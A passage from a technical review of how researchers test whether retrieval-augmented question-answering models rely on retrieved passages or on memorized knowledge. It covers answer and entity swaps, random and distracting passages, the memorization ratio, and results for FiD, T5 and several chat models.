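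The falls in score seem to compare different sets of questions, so their exact sizes are less certain than two decimal places imply. The "normal" scores are identical to the models' averages over the full test sets, and one of them, 74.56%, does not correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 800, even over three training runs, while all the scores with altered results do. This mismatch doesn't much affect the main finding, because both reinforcement-trained versions answered the same 800 questions with irrelevant results, and their scores differed by 10.9 points.

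The 16.62-point fall also reflects factors other than the use of evidence. The two versions started from the same fine-tuned model, so they probably store similar amounts of factual knowledge. Yet with the "nothing found" note, the version rewarded for faithfulness scored 13.1 points lower. It may have learned not to answer from memory, or it may have followed the instruction in its prompt to point out insufficient evidence. A closed-book run without that instruction would help to distinguish questions the model declines to answer from questions it cannot answer.

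The note also lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 3.9 points more than irrelevant results did across the three models. Medical text about other conditions may have occasionally been useful, or the note may have encouraged the models to give up. The measured dependence on retrieved evidence therefore varies somewhat with the choice of control.

### Testing a finished model or retraining it

Chen, Zhang and Cai changed the search results only at inference, after the models had been trained. Retraining a model on the changed passages, as Kaushik and Lipton did, shows only what it can learn to do without the right evidence.

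Kashani Motlagh and colleagues used retraining to study a policy that decides whether to keep the model's first answer or revise it. The policy, a fine-tuned copy of the answering model, reads the question, the first answer and the retrieved passages, and decides before the answering model writes a revision. With the right passages, it raised accuracy by 1.10 to 1.33 points over always revising, depending on the retriever.

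They then gave each question the passages retrieved for a different question, in both the training and test data, and retrained the policy. Its gain fell to between 0.18 and 0.25 points. When they replaced every token of the evidence with the same neutral token, the gain was between 0.18 and 0.23 points. The two answers available for each question stayed the same throughout, so only the information given to the policy changed.

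Good decisions about when to revise therefore depend largely on having the right evidence. But these results don't show how the original policy would perform with shuffled evidence at inference. It might do much worse than the retrained policy, because it learned from passages that were usually relevant, while the retrained policy could learn that its passages were useless. This probably also explains why shuffled and masked evidence gave such similar results, since irrelevant text does less harm to a model that has learned to ignore it.

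### Can random passages improve accuracy?

Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Power of Noise* that adding random documents to useful ones could improve accuracy by up to 35%. They kept the useful documents, so their result is consistent with the collapse of FiD when it received only random passages.

In one experiment, four small language models received a gold passage and a varying number of random ones. The effect of the random passages depended heavily on the gold passage's position. When the gold passage came last, next to the question, Llama 2's accuracy rose from 56.4% with no random passages to 58.6% with 14. MPT's rose from 21.5% to 29.3% with four, while Falcon's never rose. When the gold passage came first, 14 random passages lowered Llama 2's accuracy to 35.3%. Hard negatives were much more harmful than random passages when the gold passage came last, with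 14 of them lowering Llama 2's accuracy to 41.2%.

The 35% figure comes from a more realistic experiment, in which Llama 2 received retrieved passages that might or might not contain the answer. With four of these passages, its accuracy was 18.7%, and adding 15 random passages raised it to 25.3%. That is a relative gain of 35%, or 6.6 percentage points. Strings of random words also helped, so the gain can't have come from the content of the added text. Cuconasu and colleagues suggested that the extra text might prevent a known failure in which a model's attention becomes too concentrated.

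*The Powerless Noise* suggests that the original prompt and output limit explain at least part of the effect. The prompt asked for an answer of at most five tokens, or "NO-RES" if no document contained one. It also lacked the chat format that some of the models were trained on, and the experimenters cut off every output after 15 tokens. The reproduction study first confirmed the original results, then tested newer models and changed these settings. The revised setup used the chat format, allowed outputs of up to 100 tokens, and dropped the five-token limit and the "NO-RES" option.

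| Model | Original prompt, gold passage only | Original prompt, 14 random passages added | Revised prompt, gold passage only | Revised prompt, 14 random passages added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 60.9% | 61.0% | 81.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3 | 14.6% | 67.9% | 87.0% | 85.1% |
| Mistral | 75.9% | 72.4% | 85.7% | 84.4% |
| Falcon3 | 71.3% | 68.6% | 85.7% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 59.6% | 52.3% | 87.1% | 86.8% |

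Llama 3 is the clearest case. With the original prompt, random passages seemed to raise its accuracy by 53 points. But 73.6% of its outputs were placeholders, such as a row of underscores, instead of answers. The random passages did not help it find the answer. They made this malfunction less common. With the revised prompt, all five models did slightly worse when they received random passages. (A second revised prompt left a small gain for Qwen2.5, from 76.1% to 78.4%.)

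These corrected runs always included the gold passage, so they don't settle whether random text helps with ordinary retrieved passages, where the 35% gain appeared. They do show that experimenters should read the raw outputs before interpreting any difference between conditions, because truncated answers and unfilled blanks can produce a large difference that has nothing to do with evidence.

### Distracting passages

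Hard negatives differ widely in how much harm they do. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured this by giving a model a question $q$ and one irrelevant passage $p$, with an instruction to answer from the passage or output "NO-RESPONSE". The distracting effect is the probability that the model fails to abstain:

$$DE_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

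A score near 1 means the model almost always answers, even though the passage doesn't contain the answer. The model might be answering from memory despite the instruction, so Amiraz and colleagues mainly use the score to compare passages for the same question.

They then placed irrelevant passages beside the gold passage for questions from Natural Questions. Across seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, a passage with a score below 0.2 lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points, while one with a score above 0.8 lowered it by 5.9 to 11.5 points.

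*CUE-R* instead reported identical scores for easy, medium and hard replacements, possibly because its experiment was designed differently. Amiraz and colleagues kept the gold passage, so the correct answer was available and a distracting passage could draw the model away from it. Jain and Vedam removed a passage the model needed, which left it with much less accuracy to lose. They also defined hardness by shared keywords, which may not predict how misleading a passage is.

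Amiraz and colleagues found that the irrelevant passages a retriever ranks highest tend to be the most distracting, and that reranking, in which a second model reorders the results, makes the top ones even more distracting. The revision experiments fit this pattern. When none of the retrieved passages contained a known correct answer, revision made 16.5% of correct first answers wrong with DPR and 21.1% with a reranked keyword search. In one case, Kashani Motlagh and colleagues asked when the Golden State Warriors won their first NBA championship. The model correctly answered 1947, but changed its answer to 2015 after retrieving passages about the team's 2015–2018 seasons. A test that uses hard negatives may therefore become harder as the retriever improves, which makes results from different systems difficult to compare.

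Training can also greatly change how a model responds to irrelevant passages. Amiraz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 800 questions from Natural Questions, paired with highly distracting passages. On questions from another dataset, TriviaQA, its accuracy without a relevant passage rose from 39.8% to 68.9%. The 800 training questions can't have taught it all those facts, so the model almost certainly had many of the answers stored before fine-tuning but didn't give them. Its accuracy with a relevant passage barely changed, from 86.4% to 87.0%, so the gap between the two conditions shrank from 46.6 points to 18.1.

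## Swapping an entity in the question and the passages together

A joint entity swap, like the earlier change from the Nobel Prize to the Fields Medal, changes only a name in the question and passages. It keeps the evidence, which random passages remove. An unchanged answer therefore suggests that the model did not recall it from memory.

### One hundred questions with a familiar name swapped in

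Liu and colleagues ran this test on FiD to study generalization, not evidence use. On Natural Questions, FiD scored lower (47.7%) when a question included an entity absent from the training questions, and they wanted to know whether the unfamiliar names themselves were the cause. If so, replacing them with familiar names should raise the score.

They started with questions for which at least one retrieved passage contained the correct answer, so that retrieval failures would not affect the comparison. Of these, they kept only questions with a single linked entity, so that replacing it would not change the meaning of the rest of the question. They replaced that entity in both the question and its passages with one from the training set. The new entity could not already appear in either, so the passages contained no competing facts about it. They ran the same trained model on the altered versions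 of 100 eligible questions and compared its answers with the original ones.

One question about an unfamiliar entity is who played the detective in *Little Boy Blue*, a British television drama. A retrieved passage names Stephen Graham. As an illustration, the title could be replaced in both with *Law & Order*, which appears in a training question. The edited question would be who played the detective in *Law & Order*, and the edited passage would falsely state that Stephen Graham did. A model that uses the passage should still answer "Stephen Graham", while one that answers from memory should name a member of the real cast, such as Jesse L. Martin.

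FiD gave the same answer on 73 of the 100 questions. If these are a random sample of the eligible questions, the 95% interval is about 64% to 81%. Some of the 27 changes are not evidence about the model. In one case, the entity linker marked too many words around the song title "Jai Ho", and in another, the two answers, "624 CE" and "13 March 624 CE", differed only in precision.

Three of the edited questions turned a wrong answer into a right one. Liu and colleagues concluded that FiD forms good representations of new entities from the surrounding text, and that specific unfamiliar entities are not the main bottleneck. The three corrections support this. The retriever found an answer-bearing passage for 83.1% of the unfamiliar-entity questions, and if FiD got almost none of the others right, it answered about 57% of the usable ones correctly. So perhaps 40 of the 100 answers were wrong to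 begin with, and familiar names fixed only three of them. (The number of right answers that became wrong would complete the picture, but they don't report it.)

The new names were familiar, so FiD could have answered from memory about them, but it mostly didn't. Memory of the named entity therefore explains few of the 73 unchanged answers.

But recall was least likely on these questions, since the closed-book models got few of them right. Those models did far better on questions with a paraphrase in the training set, which the experiment did not include. FiD would probably keep fewer of its answers on such questions, but we can't tell how many fewer from these 100.

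### Reading, recalling and matching the type

An unchanged answer doesn't show that FiD connected the answer to the entity in the question. Suppose a model uses only the fact that the question asks for an actor, and picks the most prominent actor in the passages. It would answer "Stephen Graham" before and after the joint swap, because the swap changes neither the type of answer nor the candidates. This behaviour, type-matching, depends on the passages but ignores what they say about the entity in the question.

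An experimenter can distinguish the three behaviours by editing the question and the passages independently, which gives a two-by-two design. The table shows the expected answers, assuming that the recalling model knows the casts of both programmes.

| Question asks about | Passages describe | Model that reads | Model that recalls | Model that matches the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Little Boy Blue* | *Little Boy Blue* | Stephen Graham | Stephen Graham | Stephen Graham |
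| *Law & Order* | *Law & Order* (edited) | Stephen Graham | Jesse L. Martin | Stephen Graham |
| *Law & Order* | *Little Boy Blue* | No supported answer | Jesse L. Martin | Stephen Graham |
| *Little Boy Blue* | *Law & Order* (edited) | No supported answer | Stephen Graham | Stephen Graham |

These predictions follow from what each model uses to answer. Let $q = 1$ if the experimenter has swapped the entity in the question and $q = 0$ otherwise, and define $p$ the same way for the passages. The reading model keeps its answer only when $q = p$, because otherwise the passages describe a different entity from the one in the question. The recalling model keeps its answer only when $q = 0$, regardless of $p$. The type-matching model always keeps its answer.

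The joint swap therefore separates recall from the other two behaviours but can't separate reading from type-matching. A question-only swap can, because the reading model should stop answering "Stephen Graham" while the type-matching model should keep giving that answer. Across both swaps, the reading model changes its answer only under the question-only swap, the recalling model under both, and the type-matching model under neither. Swapping the entity only in the passages would also identify type-matching when combined with the joint swap, but it requires editing up to 100 passages instead of one question.

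Models like FiD are trained to always produce an answer, which complicates the question-only swap. After the swap, no passage supports any answer, so a model that normally relies on the passages might give the most plausible name it can find. An unchanged answer would then show how the model guesses, which isn't necessarily how it answered the original question. The test works better if the model can decline to answer.

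Liu and colleagues report only the joint swap, so the evidence on whether FiD chooses an answer only because it is the right type is indirect. Some of that evidence counts against the idea. FiD did well with one gold passage among 99 random ones, which would have contained many names, dates and places of the right type, so it must have used more of the question than the type of answer to find the gold passage.

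Another experiment ruled out a simple form of type-matching, in which the model picks whichever plausible answer the passages mention most often. Liu and colleagues took 544 questions that FiD had answered wrongly and for which the passages mentioned its answer more often than the correct one. They masked some mentions of FiD's answer until the two were equally common. When they ran FiD again, it got only 44 questions right, so in most cases the difference in mentions had not caused the error.

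FiD sometimes gives an answer of the right type about the wrong thing. When asked how many farmers there are in the USA, it answered 2.2 million, which one passage gave as the number of farms. The correct answer, 3.2 million, was in another passage from the same article. Replacing "USA" with another country in both the question and the passages would probably not change FiD's answer, so the test would count this mistake as a stable answer.

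### Question-only swaps with a new correct answer

One way to avoid the missing answer is to choose a new entity for which the question has a correct answer, and let the system search again. Kumar and Mishra (2026) did this in *Query-Side Attacks on GNN-Based KGQA* with a system that answers from a knowledge graph, a database of facts about entities and the relations between them. An entity linker finds the question's entity in the graph, a retriever collects the facts around it, and a neural network picks the answer from those facts. A language model then writes it out.

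The researchers had another language model replace the main entity in each question with a different one from the same domain. The swap also changed the correct answer, so they treated it as a diagnosis of the entity linker rather than an attack on the system. The table gives results for two question sets, ComplexWebQuestions and WebQSP.

| Measure | ComplexWebQuestions | WebQSP |
|---|---|---|
| Linker finds a correct entity, original questions | 57.4% | 68.3% |
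| Linker finds a correct entity, swapped questions | 23.1% | 14.1% |
| Correct answers, original questions | 52.9% | 74.3% |
| Correct answers, swapped questions | 0.31% | 0.06% |
| Correct answers, swapped questions with the right entity supplied | 8.2% | 44.6% |

The swap doesn't explain the whole drop in accuracy. The scores on the original questions did not rely on the automatic linker. When Kumar and Mishra used that linker and reworded only the relation in each question, the system scored 20.3% and 50.9%, which are fairer baselines. Also, 45.6% of the swapped ComplexWebQuestions had no answer in the graph because the new entity lacked the required chain of facts. Accuracy on the answerable ones was still only 0.31%, but it rose to 14.1% when the system was given the right entity.

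The partial recovery, especially on WebQSP, suggests that much of the failure came from the linker. It is little help in judging whether the answering component uses its evidence. The low scores count only new correct answers, so they don't distinguish a system that repeated the old answer from one that made a different mistake.

A model could get a perfect score by picking any answer of the right type, because searching again replaces the candidate answers along with the question, leaving the model to choose from facts about the new entity. The two-by-two design would be better if it supplied passages about both entities and asked about each in turn. A model that reads the passages should change its answer when the question changes, whereas type-matching alone gives no reason to expect a change. If the experimenter also makes both answers in the passages false, recall can't explain the change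 either.

### Renaming the answer

Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, replaced the answer entity's name throughout the passage, in the reference answer, and in the question if it appeared there. The correct response therefore changes, as in an answer swap. But their models answer by selecting words from the passage, so they can't produce a remembered name that the passage no longer contains. Memory can still help them choose among the names in the passage, for example if they have learned that Jack Higgins is an author.

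The researchers first used a program to find answers that were people, organisations or places such as countries and cities. They then identified the part of each name to replace and drew new names from three sources: other answers in the same test set, databases of real names, and random strings of letters. Any new name stops the model from using what it learned about the old entity. A random string is also an unfamiliar kind of name, unlike a name from the test set, so comparing the sources helps to separate the two effects. The table shows exact-match scores for BERT, averaged over five sets of replacements and three training runs.

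| Names in the test | SQuAD | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | SearchQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.2 | 64.4 | 60.0 | 69.5 | 73.4 |
| From other answers in the test set | 78.7 | 62.0 | 56.8 | 53.6 | 59.0 |
| From databases | 78.8 | 62.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 | 50.4 |
| Random strings | 76.9 | 59.0 | 49.5 | 23.6 | 25.4 |

On Natural Questions, familiar replacement names lowered scores by only 2.4 points. That fits FiD's stability on the same family of questions, although BERT had an easier task because it only had to search a single annotated passage. On SearchQA and TriviaQA, the same kind of replacement lowered scores by 15.9 and 14.4 points, and random strings lowered them by at least another 30. An odd-looking name can evidently lower scores more than the loss of knowledge about the old one does. If a joint swap introduced strange names, researchers could mistake the resulting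 drop for a sign that the model had relied on recall, so there is good reason to use familiar replacements, as Liu and colleagues did.

Yan and colleagues attribute the difference between datasets to the training data. Human annotators marked the answers in SQuAD, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, so the passages usually contain enough evidence. The other two datasets pair questions with web text that contains the answer string, whether or not the text supports the answer. Models trained on such pairs may learn to rely on memorized information about particular names. A similar difference in training probably explains why the ELI5 system ignored its passages and FiD did not.

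That probably isn't the whole explanation, because the test passages, like the training passages, can leave out facts needed to answer the question. If a passage mentions an author without saying that he is British, a model needs outside knowledge to answer a question about a British author. Once the experimenter renames him, even a perfect reader might be unable to identify him. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from questions that the edit made unanswerable.

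A stability score from one set of replacement names may not carry over to another. With database names, BERT's accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 36.3 points for places but by 19.0 for people and 16.8 for organisations. Yan and colleagues suggest that this is because models see fewer distinct place names in training. Siro and Ajayi (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, gave the entities in SQuAD African names and found that people's names were particularly hard. They also found that larger models were comparatively robust, while in Yan and colleagues' study the larger version of each model lost about as much accuracy as the smaller one.

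### Replacing names with markers

Long before these tests, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, tried to design a dataset in which recall would be useless. They built about a million questions from CNN and Daily Mail articles by removing an entity from a bullet-point summary to make each question. They worried that a model could fill many of the gaps without reading the article. For example, anyone familiar with Daily Mail headlines can guess that "cancer" fills the gap after "beat breast".

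They therefore used software to find every mention of each entity in an article and replace it with that entity's marker. In one story, the television presenter Jeremy Clarkson became "ent212" and the producer he allegedly struck became "ent193". The program reshuffled the markers every time it loaded an example, so a model could not learn that "ent212" meant Clarkson.

Replacing names with markers is more thorough than swapping one name for another, because a marker has no associations. The best model answered 63.8% of the CNN questions correctly. Choosing the most frequent entity that did not appear in the question got 39.3%, and a rule that compared the positions of matching words got 50.9%. Preventing a model from recalling answers therefore doesn't guarantee that it uses a sophisticated method to find them, and *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*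 (2016) questioned how much comprehension the task needed.

Markers also remove information that a reader might legitimately use. One question asked where a car bomb had exploded, and the model chose the marker for a province instead of the one for a city. Hermann and colleagues judged the question unanswerable because the markers no longer showed which kind of place the answer should be. Because the models were trained and tested on anonymized text, their scores don't show how a model trained on ordinary text would behave.

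### Renaming a whole collection

Replacing one name in a passage leaves other clues to the original subject. The edited passage about *Law & Order* would still describe a British drama with Stephen Graham, and a model might recognise the real programme. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by renaming entities consistently across a whole collection of documents, using names that suit each kind of entity.

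The researchers took 161,000 facts from Wikidata, a public knowledge base, and replaced the names of entities with invented ones and the dates of events with new ones. Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent, and if Toronto became Metrovale, the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. A language model wrote documents from the renamed facts, and the researchers then put the real names and dates back to make a second version. The two collections have the same sentences and the same connections between facts, and differ only in their names and dates.

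They wrote 1,200 questions in both versions, each of which requires facts from two to four documents. They define the knowledge advantage gap as

$$\mathrm{KA} = P_{\mathrm{R}} - P_{\mathrm{S}}$$

where $P_{\mathrm{R}}$ is a model's score with real names and $P_{\mathrm{S}}$ is its score with invented ones. The table gives F1 scores in the form real / invented. "Gold passages" means all the necessary documents plus enough distractors to make ten. In the last column, the model alternates between reasoning and searching.

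| Model | No passages | Gold passages | One search | Repeated searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 21.6 / 0.2 | 88.1 / 90.1 | 49.8 / 24.4 | 54.3 / 38.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19.4 / 0.6 | 75.4 / 80.3 | 37.3 / 17.2 | 46.8 / 38.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17.1 / 1.6 | 66.4 / 76.7 | 41.0 / 20.2 | 30.7 / 18.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 21.6 / 1.8 | 73.6 / 82.8 | 43.5 / 22.1 | 38.3 / 23.6 |

The models scored near zero without passages, which confirms that memory is almost useless in the invented world. With the gold passages, all four did better there than with real names, by 2.0 to 10.3 points, so they could clearly take their answers from the text. Gu and colleagues suggest that knowledge of the real entities interfered with reading. This is plausible, particularly since some of the Wikidata facts look odd with real names attached. One document dates the founding of Mumbai to 1507, and a model that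 has learned a different date might not use this one.

This is the opposite of the *MemoReason* result, where invented names lowered accuracy on reasoning questions. The difference may arise partly because the *MemoReason* extracts were originally about real entities, while the other study's documents were written around invented ones. The models and questions also differed, so it's hard to say whether familiar names generally help a model that already has the right passages.

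When the models had to search, they did much better with real names than with invented ones. After one search, GPT-5-mini's gap was 25.4 points, larger than its 21.4-point gap without passages. This was partly because the retriever's top five results contained 56.1% of the necessary documents with real names but only 45.0% with invented ones. Missing documents also do less harm when the names are real, because a model can sometimes supply the missing fact from memory. Repeated searches narrowed the gap to 16.2 points, mostly by finding more of the documents with invented names. The swap on FiD couldn't have detected a retrieval problem like this, because Liu and colleagues edited the passages after the retriever had found them.

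In a separate task, Gu and colleagues asked models to navigate from one document to another by following links. Even when GPT-5-mini could read the full text of each page, it reached its target in 52.3% of the tasks with real names and 30.6% of those with invented names. Its written reasoning shows why real names helped, since in 35% of its steps in the real-name tasks it mentioned an entity that had not yet appeared on any page it had visited.

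## Swapping the answer inside the passage

An answer swap changes only the passage, as in the earlier example where Marie Curie replaced Röntgen. A model that reads the passage should answer Curie, while one that recalls the answer from training should answer Röntgen, so researchers can count how often each answer occurs.

### The substitution framework

Longpre and colleagues describe a test item as a question $q$, its answer $a$ and a passage $c$ that contains $a$. Their program turns $(q, a, c)$ into $(q, a', c')$, where $a'$ is a new answer and $c'$ is the same passage with every mention of $a$ replaced by $a'$. It works only on questions whose answers are people, dates, numbers, organisations or locations, because software can recognise these and find others of the same type.

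The framework offers four methods for choosing $a'$, and what the test measures depends on which one the experimenter uses. The examples in the table all use the question "Who do you meet at the gates of heaven?" and a passage in which Saint Peter guards the gates.

| Method | Source of the new answer | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alias substitution | Another name for the same entity | Simon Peter | Whether a harmless change of wording affects the answer |
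| Corpus substitution | An answer of the same type from the same dataset | Mary Quant | Whether the model follows the passage or its memory |
| Type-swap substitution | An answer of a different type | The United Nations | Whether the model accepts an obviously wrong answer |
| Popularity substitution | An entity of the same type with a chosen number of Wikipedia page views | John Wayne | Whether the fame of the new entity matters |

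Alias substitution works as a control, because the passage stays true and either name is correct. Even so, the model gave some third answer at least 15% of the time. Not every change after a corpus substitution is therefore a reaction to false information. (Some of these third answers were correct but worded differently, and some automatic swaps produce awkward passages.)

The main experiments used T5, the same model family used for the closed-book scores on Natural Questions. Longpre and colleagues trained it to answer from DPR's top-ranked passage. In the test, they bypassed the retriever and gave the model either a gold passage or its altered version, so a failed search could not affect the result.

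### The memorization ratio

The test includes only questions that the model answers correctly when given the original passage. If a model cannot find "Germany" in the original passage, its failure to find "Taiwan" in the altered one does not show whether the model relied on memory.

For the remaining questions, let $p_o$ be the share on which the model still gives the original answer and $p_s$ the share on which it gives the substitute. The memorization ratio is

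$$M = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. After the swap, it gives the original answer to 120 of the 600, the substitute to 280 and something else to 200. Its memorization ratio is 120/400, or 30%. A second model gives the original answer to 30 of its 600, the substitute to 70 and something else to 500. Its ratio is also 30% (30/100), but it followed the passage on only 12% of the questions, compared with 47% for the first model. The ratio ignores "other" answers, so it is hard to interpret without $p_o$ and $p_s$.

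The filter also establishes only that the model can answer with the passage, not that it could answer without it. A model that has never learned who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics has no remembered answer to conflict with "Marie Curie". This is common on Natural Questions. *DisentQA* (Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues, 2022) reports that an 11-billion-parameter version of T5, given no passages, answered only 27.7% of the 1,365 questions selected for answer swaps. So a low memorization ratio can mean that a model prefers its passages, or just that it doesn't remember much.

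### When T5 fell back on memory

After corpus substitution, the T5 model trained on Natural Questions rarely gave the substitute answer on more than half of the questions. It gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, depending on the question set. A model trained on NewsQA, a dataset of questions about news articles, gave the original answer up to 75% of the time.

The memorization ratio depended most obviously on overlap with the training data. It was 29.5% on the training questions themselves and 27.1% on development questions whose answers appeared in training, but only 1.5% on development questions whose answers did not. Most of what the model recalled therefore seems to have come from fine-tuning on Natural Questions, not from the general text it had seen before.

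Longpre and colleagues also compared versions of T5 ranging from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. On the training questions and the familiar development questions, the ratio rose from below 15% to at least 50%. It rose for the largest models even on unfamiliar questions. Larger models memorize more, so the passage conflicts with their memory more often. This could raise the ratio even if they don't give memory any more weight when a conflict occurs.

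The quality of the retriever used in training also had a clear effect. The researchers trained separate readers on passages from different positions in the search rankings, using DPR and the keyword-matching method TF-IDF. The less often the training passages contained the answer, the more often the reader later ignored an altered passage. Gold passages in training reduced the ratio. This experiment tests the explanation suggested earlier for the difference between FiD and the ELI5 system more directly, because the training passages varied while the task and the kind of model stayed the same.

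On familiar questions whose answers were people, the model was also more likely to adopt a new name if many people looked it up on Wikipedia. The name's popularity made little difference on unfamiliar questions.

In type swaps, the model kept the original answer most often when that answer was a date or number and the new one was a name or place. On questions close to the training data, it did so at least 83% of the time. This may be reasonable, since a passage that gives "the United Nations" as a date is evidently unreliable.

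Readers that select a span of the passage had a memorization ratio near zero. This was almost inevitable because the original answer was no longer in the passage, as with the BERT models in the renaming experiments. A more informative result is that these readers selected neither the original answer nor its replacement at least 15% of the time, and 27% of the time on NewsQA, although they had answered all of these questions correctly before the swap.

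### Training on altered passages

If reader models learn during training to ignore passages, different training should correct this. Longpre and colleagues made an altered copy of each retrieved training passage that contained a correct answer and added these copies to the training set, enlarging it by about a quarter. The accuracy columns in the table show exact match on unaltered passages.

| Questions | Ratio before | Ratio after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
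|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, training set | 29.5% | 2.6% | 70.9% | 64.9% |
| Natural Questions, answer seen in training | 27.1% | 1.9% | 62.7% | 64.2% |
| Natural Questions, answer not seen in training | 1.5% | 0.0% | 32.9% | 40.0% |
| NewsQA | 9.3% | 0.6% | 21.4% | 25.8% |

Accuracy fell by 6.0 points on the training questions, where memorized answers are most useful. (Longpre and colleagues report a change of 5.0, but their scores differ by 6.0.) Accuracy rose by 7.1 points on questions with unseen answers and by 4.4 points on NewsQA. The model apparently became better at finding answers in unfamiliar passages once memorizing answers no longer worked as well.

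Aharoni and colleagues extended this approach by training the 11-billion-parameter T5 to give two answers, one from the passage and one from memory. The training data paired questions with their original passages, altered passages, random passages or no passage. When the passage was random or missing, the correct passage-based answer was "unanswerable".

Aharoni and colleagues first tested models that give only one answer. After ordinary training, the model gave the substitute answer on 66.8% of altered passages. Adding altered passages to the training data raised this to 79.6%, and adding empty and random passages as well raised it to 85.0%. Accuracy on the original passages hardly changed, going from 79.3% to 78.3%. Oddly, the final model did better on altered passages than on the originals, and the researchers suggest that it may have learned to recognise edited text.

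The two-answer model gave nearly the same results for the answer it drew from the passage, but its other answer, which was meant to come from memory, also depended on the passage. That answer's accuracy was 31.1% with no passage, 30.2% with a random one, 44.7% with an altered one and 74.9% with the original. When an altered passage named Robert Remak instead of Sigmund Freud as the founder of psychoanalysis, the model gave "Austrian neurologist Robert Remak" as both answers.

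The 44.7% is notable because the model recalled the correct answer more often with the altered passages, which no longer contained it, than with no passage. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the model used hints in the remaining text. So when a model gives the original answer after a swap, the passage may have helped it remember.

### From one passage to a hundred

The T5 reader in the 2021 experiments received one passage at a time, whereas FiD normally receives a hundred. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, repeated the test on FiD, replacing the answer in every retrieved passage that mentioned it. Each row of the table is for a model trained and tested with the same number of passages. "Answer found" is the share of questions for which at least one retrieved passage contained the answer.

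| Passages | Natural Questions, answer found | Natural Questions, ratio | TriviaQA, answer found | TriviaQA, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.5% | 14.1% | 67.1% | 34.8% |
| 5 | 72.9% | 4.8% | 81.7% | 16.9% |
| 20 | 83.1% | 2.0% | 85.7% | 14.5% |
| 50 | 86.8% | 2.1% | 87.2% | 10.6% |
| 100 | 88.7% | 3.6% | 87.9% | 8.5% |

With a hundred passages, FiD almost never gave the original answer. This seems to be due to the number of passages in training rather than at test time, since a model trained with a hundred passages but tested with one had a ratio of 1.5% on Natural Questions. Training with more passages also makes it more likely that one of them contains the answer, so this could be the same effect that Longpre and colleagues found when they varied the retriever.

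Even when the ratio was low, many answers matched neither the original nor the substitute. With a hundred passages from Natural Questions, FiD gave the original answer to 2.4% of questions and the substitute to 64.5%, so about a third of its answers were neither.

Memory seemed to matter more when the passages disagreed. Chen, Zhang and Choi altered only a random half of the passages that mentioned the answer. On Natural Questions, FiD gave the original answer 52% of the time and the substitute 25%. On TriviaQA, it gave the original 59% of the time and the substitute 15%. The researchers concluded that the model uses parametric knowledge to break ties.

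Implausible substitutes don't seem to explain much of the preference for the original answer. Random substitutes can be absurd, and one altered passage named "Heartbreak Hotel" as the team that the Detroit Lions played on Thanksgiving. But when the substitutes were answers that are correct under a different reading of the question, models still favored the original 51% to 27%, compared with 52% to 25% for random entities on the same questions. Memorized training answers can't be the whole explanation either, since models also favored the original on questions whose answers never appeared in training. Some of the preference may come from the rest of the passage, which still describes the original answer.

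Another experiment revealed a weakness in the swap test. Chen, Zhang and Choi left the answer in place but edited the sentences around it so that they no longer supported it, for example by negating a statement that the 1995 Buffalo Bills won their division. When they edited every sentence containing the answer this way, FiD with a hundred passages still gave that answer 71% of the time.

FiD rarely gave the original answer once it was missing from the passages, so memory can't explain most of these responses. The model must have copied the name or date from a sentence that denied it. In an answer-swap test, this would count as successful use of the evidence, because a model that copies a likely-looking name adopts the substitute just as readily as one that understands the sentence. So this test, like the joint entity swap, can show whether a model relies on the passage or on memory, but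 not whether it understands the passage.

### Testing what the model knows first

Later experiments dealt with the gap in the filter by first asking each question without a passage. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) used 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, dates, sports records, names and places. For each one, they altered the answer in a supporting document by varying amounts. A drug dose could range from a tenth of the true value to ten times it, and a name could change slightly ("Bob Green" to "Rob Greene") or comically ("Blob Lawnface").

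The table covers cases where the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong. The last column gives the memorization ratio, calculated from the two columns before it.

| Model | Neither answer | Kept its own answer | Adopted the false answer | Memorization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 10.2% | 58.5% | 31.3% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet | 16.3% | 43.6% | 40.1% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 12.2% | 38.8% | 49.0% | 44% |
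| GPT-4o | 6.5% | 32.7% | 60.8% | 35% |
| Llama 3 | 26.3% | 20.8% | 52.9% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 | 13.7% | 23.7% | 62.6% | 27% |

These ratios are far higher than FiD's, but they aren't directly comparable. Every question here involves a real conflict, whereas many of FiD's questions probably did not. These models were also trained differently from FiD, and none was trained specifically to answer from Wikipedia passages.

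Without a document, Claude Opus and GPT-4o answered about the same share of questions correctly (46.3% and 46.7%), but GPT-4o adopted false answers from documents almost twice as often. How much a model remembers therefore doesn't determine how it resolves a conflict between its memory and the document. Both models were also selective, adopting the document's answer about 90% of the time when it was right and their own was wrong.

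Models were less likely to adopt a false answer when it was far from the truth, much as the six models in *Cited but Unused* responded differently to near and distant dates. They were also less likely to adopt a false answer when they had assigned a high probability to their own. Across the six subjects, a 10-point rise in that probability lowered the rate of following the document by 1 to 4.5 points.

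GPT-4 followed documents more often when told to rely only on them than when told to use its judgement. A model's memorization ratio therefore also depends on the wording of the prompt.

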